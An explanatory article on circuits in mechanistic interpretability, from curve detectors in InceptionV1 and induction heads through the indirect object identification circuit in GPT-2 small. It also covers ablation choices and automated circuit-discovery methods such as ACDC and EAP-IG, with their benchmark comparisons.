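# Circuits in neural networks: how the idea was shaped in language models and how it carries over to images, video and other inputs

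## What a circuit is and where the idea came from

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that researchers believe does one identifiable job, such as detecting a curve in a picture or continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in a text. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. A group at OpenAI established this use of the term in a March 2020 essay about an image classifier, and work on language models has since changed its meaning twice. As a result, "we found the circuit for X" can be a claim about a network's weights or about its behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, and the two claims need different evidence.

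### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Many image networks use ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron takes input from two others with weights 3 and −4. If their activations are 2 and 1, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron's activation is 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −2 and ReLU gives zero. An active neuron therefore excites a later neuron through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one.

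Activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights through gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm or labels the neurons. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, which determine everything the program does but are in a form that no one designed for reading.

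Every definition of a circuit starts by representing a neural network's whole computation as a graph. A node is a unit of the computation, and an edge passes one node's output to another. A subgraph is any selection of nodes together with edges between them. The definitions differ on what counts as a node and what a subgraph must do to count as a circuit.

### Curve detectors in an image classifier

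In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but Olah and colleagues proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights. They organised the proposal around three claims, which they meant to be speculative. They modelled these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

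The first claim is that features are the basic unit of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. Olah and colleagues hold that these directions typically respond to a describable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. The essay's glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons or directions. Two nodes have an edge between them if they lie in adjacent layers, and the edge has the same weight as in the original network. The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks.

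A weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the two neurons it connects do. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore describes the method as two steps, neither of them easy: understand the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. At the time of that talk, his group had a good understanding of roughly 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons, with about 80 per cent coverage of the early layers.

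The best-known example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels at a preferred orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for calling these neurons "curve detectors". An image optimised from scratch to maximise one neuron's activation shows a curve. The ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. As a picture is rotated, one detector's response fades and its neighbour's rises. The other three arguments concern the weights. They examine how earlier neurons build the detector, what later neurons use it for, and whether weights set by hand can reproduce its behaviour.

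A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, tests one of the ten neurons more closely. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing the activations, and the strong activations corresponded well to the crops that contained curves. The neuron is active in 11 per cent of cases, usually only slightly, and many of the weakly activating crops show no obvious curve. Weighted by activation size, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the rest are faint curves that Cammarata missed. Tiny changes to a drawn curve can also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" is a good but slightly idealised short description of the neuron.

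The circuit explains how the network computes this response. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to each later detector by a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early and a late detector have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron's sum therefore grows when the early detectors find a short piece of curve, running in the right direction, at each point along the arc. The weights along the arc are negative for an early detector of the opposite orientation, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum. The grids for the next detector in the family have the same pattern, slightly rotated. Together, the weights can be read as an algorithm that, for each orientation, adds up small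 matching arcs along a larger arc and subtracts for conflicting ones.

That reading leaves out the ReLU between two consecutive sets of weights, because each grid is the product of the two. It also leaves out the detectors' many small connections to other neurons, and nobody has worked out what those connections do.

In the strongest check, Olah's group wrote a short Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in a set of artificial curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) measured how the artificial and natural detectors respond to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, and found that the artificial ones closely matched the natural ones. This comes close to showing that the algorithm is sufficient, but only for reproducing the activations of ten neurons in an early layer. The experiment did not test which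 category InceptionV1 assigns to a photograph.

A deeper circuit spans four layers and detects dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both and respond to a dog's head facing either way. When the group removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. Olah and colleagues think the proper test of a circuit is whether someone who understands it can predict what a change to its weights will do.

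They had much less evidence for universality, and they call it anecdotal. They found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, and help to find the edges of objects. These findings support universality for a few low-level features in one broad type of network. To support it for circuits, they would also need to compare the weights between those features across models, which they had not yet done.

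### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than some subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be told apart from the weight alone.

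A circuit for cars suggests where such neurons come from. A neuron in one of the middle layers, mixed4c, detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature has no neuron of its own and is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The essay calls this superposition and explains it by geometry. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can thus store more features than it has neurons, provided that features which share neurons seldom occur together, as is the case for cars and dogs in photographs.

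The definition of a circuit still holds under superposition because a node can be a direction, but researchers first have to find the right directions. In 2020 the group could only hope to "unfold" a network into pure features, and later feature circuits depend on methods that do something similar.

### What changes in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, whose parts differ from those of InceptionV1. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a bank of ordinary neurons. Heads and MLP blocks (together, the model's components) take their input from the residual stream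 and add their output back into it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP blocks as processing information within a position and attention as moving it between positions.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at a position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. In models that generate text from left to right, a head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is a standard subject of circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

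In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an attempt to do for transformers what the earlier group had done for InceptionV1. The teams overlapped, and Olah, by then at Anthropic, led the new project. Even so, the team wrote that the approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models, for several reasons.

Attention has no counterpart in a convolutional network. The weight between two neurons in InceptionV1 is fixed for a given offset, but the amount of information that flows between two positions in a transformer depends on the text. The attention score that controls this flow is a product of two vectors, one from each position, so the circuit that computes it is bilinear, whereas the earlier circuits were linear between ReLUs.

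The residual stream also lacks what the paper calls a privileged basis. In InceptionV1, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but nothing similar acts on the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get exactly the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything, which undermines the method of inspecting units one at a time. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

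MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, so the old method should in principle work on them, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding neurons they could interpret. They therefore studied models with no MLP blocks and at most two layers of attention. They call this a major weakness, since MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The two halves of an attention head

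The residual stream makes up for some of these difficulties because it is a plain sum. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum of separate outputs, so each head can be treated as its own unit. Everything that reads from the stream does so linearly, apart from a normalisation step that the paper sets aside. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer therefore gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however many layers lie between them. This means any earlier part of a transformer can have an edge to any later part, whereas edges in the 2020 definition joined only adjacent layers.

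A similar rearrangement splits the head itself. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices, here Q, K, V and O. In the standard account, position i produces a query Qxᵢ and every position j produces a key Kxⱼ. The dot product of the two is the attention score, and softmax turns the scores for position i into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then averages the values Vxⱼ with those weights and multiplies the result by O. Multiplied out, this becomes two formulas:

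score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Q and K occur only as the product QᵀK, and O and V only as the product OV. The QK product determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV product determines what it copies from them and in what form. McCormick (2025) sees the novelty in applying O to the values first and the attention weights last, although working code applies the weights before O for speed. On this reading, each position has a finished message, and the head takes a weighted average of these messages.

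Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They extend the QK circuit back to the tokens that determine the score, and the OV circuit from a token forward to the logits. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because all the non-linearity is in the recorded weights.

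For a model with one attention layer, this yields a nearly complete description. The logits are a sum of contributions from separate paths. One path goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding and can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a path whose effect depends on an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next token. The QK part links the earlier token to the current one, and the OV part links the earlier token to the candidate. Because nothing within the head links the current token to the candidate, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The paper reports many such errors, which can be read from the weights.

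A complete description can still be too large for anyone to keep in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of it to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. Summary statistics help a little. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy, meaning that they raise the probability of the tokens they attend to (those they give a high attention weight).

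### The induction head

In a two-layer model, heads in the first layer add their outputs to the residual stream, which heads in the second layer then read. These outputs can affect a second-layer head's queries, keys or values. The paper's main discovery, the induction head, relies on their effect on the keys.

In the token sequence A B … A, B follows the first A, and A occurs again later. A reader who has noticed the pattern will guess that B comes next. Two heads produce this guess as follows.

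1. A head in the first layer, the previous token head, attends from each position to the one before it. At B it therefore attends to A, and it adds to B's residual stream a vector that encodes "the token before this one was A".
2. The induction head, in the second layer, is now at the last token, the second A. Its query encodes "A". Its keys come from residual streams that carry the added vectors, so the key at B encodes "preceded by A". Query and key match, the score is high, and the head attends to B.
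3. The OV part of the induction head copies. It raises the logit of the token it attends to, and B becomes the more likely continuation.

A one-layer model cannot do this because each key can encode only the token at its own position (and perhaps the position itself). A head at the second A could find the first A but could not recognise B as the token that came after it. At best, the model can attend to earlier tokens that often follow A in general. The two-layer algorithm needs no such statistics because it works the same way for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The eigenvalues of these heads' weights also support this account, indicating that the QK parts are strongly biased towards matching identical tokens and the OV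 parts towards copying.

The original account was too simple because a bug in the code behind one diagram, found later, made it look as though only the previous token head fed into the second layer. The corrected diagram shows more interaction, and two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The central mechanism was still correct. But the wiring was initially misread even though the model had only two layers and no MLP blocks, and the people who built it were studying it closely.

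Larger models made it harder to argue from weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether induction heads account for in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more of a text to work from. They studied 34 transformers, some of them large and with MLP blocks, where tracing the matrices was no longer practical. So they redefined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability. Researchers can apply this definition to a model of any size, but it no longer specifies how the head produces this behavior. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational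 for large models.

### A circuit for a task

The third meaning of the word completes this move from weights to behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph that is "responsible for some behavior". The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings. Their example is the set of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They note that this definition is coarser than the one from 2020, in which the nodes are features rather than model components.

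Wang and colleagues give the vague term "responsible" a specific meaning by treating the circuit as a function. They remove the contribution of every node outside the subgraph, run what is left, and compare its output with that of the whole model. The earlier definitions include no such step. Because it requires a choice of inputs, the resulting circuit is specific to that task and to sentences of that form.

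| | Nodes | Edges | What the circuit has to account for | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Features (neurons or directions) | Weights between adjacent layers | Nothing specified; in practice, how later features arise from earlier ones | No set of inputs in the definition |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Attention heads, token embeddings, logits | Products of weight matrices along a path through the residual stream | Attention scores and logits, path by path | No set of inputs in the definition |
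| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Components, in practice attention heads | Any interaction between nodes | The model's behaviour on a task | The inputs of that task |

A circuit can meet one definition and fail another. The curve detector circuit stops at an early layer of InceptionV1 and has no path to the output categories, so it could not classify images by itself. It still counts as a circuit under the 2020 definition, which doesn't require sufficiency. Conversely, a set of heads might reproduce a model's answers on a task even though nobody can say what the weights in those heads compute. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that a circuit should be understandable to humans, but their formal definition omits this requirement, and an automatic search for circuits can easily omit it too.

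When a circuit is defined on a set of inputs, the roles of its nodes are also specific to those inputs. The weights of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 fix their role for every image, at least approximately, but the role of a head in a task circuit is described only for that task. For example, induction heads in GPT-2 small help to signal that a name has already occurred in the sentences about Mary and John, while on a repeated random sequence they would predict the next token. Both descriptions are correct, but it would have been hard to guess either one from the other.

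Later papers sometimes conflate the meanings. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) study language models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They define a circuit as a subgraph from the inputs to the unembedding that is "sufficient to produce a target behavior", and cite the 2020 essay and a 2024 paper for this definition. The essay does not contain it. Its glossary entry mentions neither a behaviour nor an output, and an image classifier has no unembedding into a vocabulary. Kong and colleagues do not rely on the definition in their experiments, because they keep the 1,000 highest-scoring edges for each model and task and state that these are not complete circuits. But a reader who followed the citation would wrongly assume that the curve detector work was meant to meet this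 standard. It is more serious to make the opposite mistake and assume that somebody has read the weights of a subgraph because it passes a sufficiency test.

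## Finding a circuit in a language model, step by step

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components, so nobody can find a circuit by trying every subgraph. Researchers instead start from a behaviour and work out which parts of the model it depends on. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several circuit studies and found that they followed much the same workflow. Written out in full, the workflow has six steps.

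1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts on which the model shows it, and choose a score that measures it. The prompts and the score together make up the task.
2. Draw the model as a graph, at a chosen level of detail.
3. For each prompt, make a comparison input that matches it but lacks the information under study.
4. Run the model on the prompt, replace one activation with its value on the comparison input, and measure how the score changes.
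5. Keep the parts that make a difference, look for the earlier parts that feed them, and continue back to the input.
6. Work out what each remaining part does, and test that account with further experiments.

Researchers often repeat the process several times with new prompts or a finer graph. A coarse graph might have one node for each attention head and each MLP block. A finer one might separate the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values, or give each component a separate node at every token position.

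### The task and its comparison sentences

Wang and colleagues worked through these steps by hand for indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, Mary, and the wrong one is the subject, John.

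The main score is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but the right name's average probability is only 49 per cent, so about half the probability goes to other words. The logit difference leaves out those words, and it doesn't change when something in the model raises both names' scores equally.

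For the comparison sentences, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, for example "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer favours one answer. An activation from this sentence can carry the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name is repeated.

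They limited the graph to attention heads, each taken at a particular token position, and left the MLP blocks running normally, so the circuit doesn't explain what the MLP blocks contribute. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP block after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those blocks together.

### Patching back from the answer

Activation patching is the basic measurement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

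effect(S) = M(x) − M(x with S ← h̃)

where M is the score, x the original prompt, S the part under test and h̃ the activation of S on the comparison input. A large positive effect means that the model needed the information in S to get the right answer.

The result doesn't show how S had its effect. A head in layer 5 might contribute directly to the answer, or it might change what a head in layer 9 attends to. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. They choose a receiver and replace a head's output only along the direct routes to it. These routes can pass through the residual stream and MLP blocks but not through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual. If the score falls, the receiver depended directly on that head.

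Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and the last token, "to", as the position. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To see what they do with a name, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at various name tokens, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They therefore called these heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit how confident the model is when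 it makes mistakes.

Next, Wang and colleagues looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They chose the name movers' queries as the receiver because the values simply copy names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". Without patching, these heads must therefore steer attention away from the subject, so they are called S-inhibition heads.

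The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so some earlier head must already have written information there. Wang and colleagues used path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values to find four more heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John". To test what these four heads pass on, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence implied a different position for the first "John", the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When it had different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8 per cent of that size. The four heads therefore pass on mostly the position where the repeated name first appeared, rather than the name itself.

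Read from input to output, the circuit notices which name occurs twice, turns attention away from it, and copies the name that is left.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
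| Induction heads | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Last token | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Last token | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

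The circuit has 26 heads, including some weaker members of these classes. That is 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1 per cent of all (head, position) pairs. Their figure is smaller because the circuit uses each head only at the position where it matters.

The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' copying directly on those heads' weights. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they relied on attention patterns and patching, and they say they skipped the weight checks for lack of time. They also did not work out how an induction head, which normally helps predict the next token, produces a pointer here.

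### What to put in place of a removed part

A subgraph can't be run on its own. As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, each remaining node still needs all its inputs, including those from edges outside the circuit. Researchers have to choose values for these outside inputs, and they usually do so in one of three ways.

Zero ablation sets the missing contribution to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for most heads. If a head's output always has a large constant part, later nodes may rely on that constant, and removing it can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

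They chose mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Suppose that a head's output is a constant c plus a part v(x) that depends on the sentence. Its average is c plus the average of v(x). Ablation therefore removes the differences between sentences but keeps c, which later nodes may depend on. What gets removed depends on the reference set. Every sentence of the Mary and John kind repeats a name. If a head signals this repetition, averaging over those sentences would leave the signal in place, and the rest of the model could still use it.

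Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. They computed a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. These averages preserve grammatical information, including whatever the model uses to predict that a name comes next. So the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name after "gave a drink to".

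The third choice is to use the activation from a single matched comparison input. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with 73 or a higher number. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the sentence natural and removes that constraint. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push a model into states that no real input would produce. However, the circuit can still use any information the two inputs share.

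Replacing activations with those from comparison inputs can also fail. Conmy and colleagues tested their search on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. The search did poorly when it used activations from comparison inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros. In a trained language model, a natural comparison input is usually easier to justify than zeros, but any report of a circuit still has to state which ablation produced it.

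### Automating the search

Path patching by hand takes a great deal of time and judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching part of the workflow with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the complete graph G and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one at a time, setting each to its value on the comparison input. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes an edge for good when

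D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another and is zero if they are identical. A higher threshold τ lets ACDC delete more edges, which makes the circuit smaller.

On a task like the one with the war dates, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. The method was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the comparison inputs and the score, and in one case on the order in which it tried the edges. On indirect object identification, it missed the negative name movers when the score was the logit difference, because these heads work against the right answer and removing them improves that score. With KL divergence, it found them only at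 very small thresholds.

ACDC also needs a forward pass, meaning a full run of the model, for every edge it tries. *Attribution patching*, a cheaper approximation, replaces these runs with calculus. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplied this rate by the size of the replacement:

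change in score ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

Here L is the score, e is the edge's activation on the original prompt, and e′ is its activation on the comparison input. Two forward passes give e and e′ for every edge, and one backward pass, which also computes gradients during training, gives all the rates. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then ranks the edges by the absolute size of the estimate and keeps the top k. ACDC tries each edge once, so its number of passes grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues call this growth exponential, which overstates the difference between the methods. For GPT-2 small, EAP needs three passes, compared with tens of thousands for ACDC.

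EAP assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations, which is often false. On a small model, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates matched exact patching only weakly, with an R² of 0.27. EAP tended to estimate effects at about twice their actual size. KL divergence also can't serve as the score for EAP, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero there. Still, EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Errors in size matter less when the estimates are used only to rank edges, and the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison.

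*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a correction called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It measures the gradient at several points between the comparison input and the original, and takes the average:

change in score ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

z and z′ are the token embeddings of the original and the comparison input, and m is typically 5. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose that the score equals an edge's activation up to a value of 1 and stays flat above that. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison input, so replacing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, and EAP estimates no effect at all. With five steps, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. These are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Multiplied by the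 change of −2, that gives −0.8, which is much closer to the true −1.

A third family of methods learns the circuit by gradient descent. In edge pruning, for example, every edge has an adjustable mask, and training switches off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find smaller circuits, but the result depends on random variation and on settings such as the learning rate.

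### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these methods on several models and tasks. For a circuit C and the full model N, it computes faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does exactly as well as the full model. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the graph, and MIB plots f against size. The area under this curve is CPR, for which higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is CMD, for which lower is better. The two measures reward different things. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can outscore the full model, which improves its CPR and worsens its CMD.

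*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition on MIB. These are some of the results for indirect object identification on GPT-2 small and a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
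| EAP with comparison inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| EAP-IG with edge filtering | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

On GPT-2, switching EAP from averages to comparison inputs cut CMD from 0.29 to 0.03, and the better gradients of EAP-IG did not lower it further. On Qwen, most of the gain came from EAP-IG. The best entries in the competition built on these methods. One team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. Another, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), took a simple average of the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. EAP-IG has no clear lead on harder material. On difficult school science questions with Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.22, against 0.18 for EAP.

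EAP's main weakness is that it sometimes fails badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5 per cent of a model's edges on the same kind of data used to find them. With EAP, faithfulness was below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases, and in four of those the circuit did no better than the fully ablated model. With EAP-IG, faithfulness was above 0.3 in all 69 cases, with a median of 0.90.

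Comparisons between EAP-IG and ACDC seem to contradict each other. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran both on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG found 60 per cent of the known heads in 87 seconds, while ACDC found 13 per cent in 55 minutes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC did better. On the paper's four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent.

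The difference probably comes from how each paper set the circuit's size. *CircuitKIT* converted ACDC's edges into a fixed number of nodes, and attributes the poor result to that conversion rather than to the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the size at which ACDC stopped, and EAP-IG needed many more edges to do as well. This makes sense because ACDC tests each deletion on a graph from which it has already removed other edges, while EAP-IG scores every edge in an intact model, and those scores can be wrong once other edges are gone. *MechRL* (2026) also found that ACDC gives small circuits but takes a lot of compute, while EAP-IG takes little compute but gives circuits of uneven size. A sensible compromise is to discard most edges with a gradient method and run ACDC on the rest. Syed and colleagues recommended this in 2023, after the combination beat EAP alone on one task.

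Newer variants have not clearly replaced EAP-IG. EAP-GP takes gradients along a different path, but in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) it did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models tested. CEAP, a variant in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), finds more similar circuits from one run to the next, but these circuits are not consistently more faithful.

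Rankings based on faithfulness alone may also be unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same method. For EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit was worse on the study's own quality measure in 24.4 per cent of pairs. With mean ablation, the figure rose to 46.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Small differences between methods on a benchmark like MIB are therefore weak evidence of which one finds the right mechanism. All of these methods also leave the last step of the workflow to a person, who has to work out what the remaining heads do.

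### What text makes easy

The procedure depends on several properties of text that researchers get without any effort.

- Text consists of discrete tokens. A researcher can swap "Mary" for "Anna" and know exactly what has changed, and the new sentence is as natural as the old one.
- Positions line up. Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token, so each sentence has the same length as its comparison and the second name in one stands where the second name stands in the other. Every activation has an obvious replacement.
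- Inputs are short. A sentence of 20 tokens gives GPT-2 small 2,880 (head, position) pairs, few enough to patch one by one.
- The answer is one word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model already produces a score for every word in it. Subtracting two of those scores measures the behaviour.

Researchers get some of these properties by choosing their prompts carefully. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that existing automated methods treat a circuit as the same at every position, even though the attention heads Wang and colleagues identified each have a role at a particular place in the sentence.

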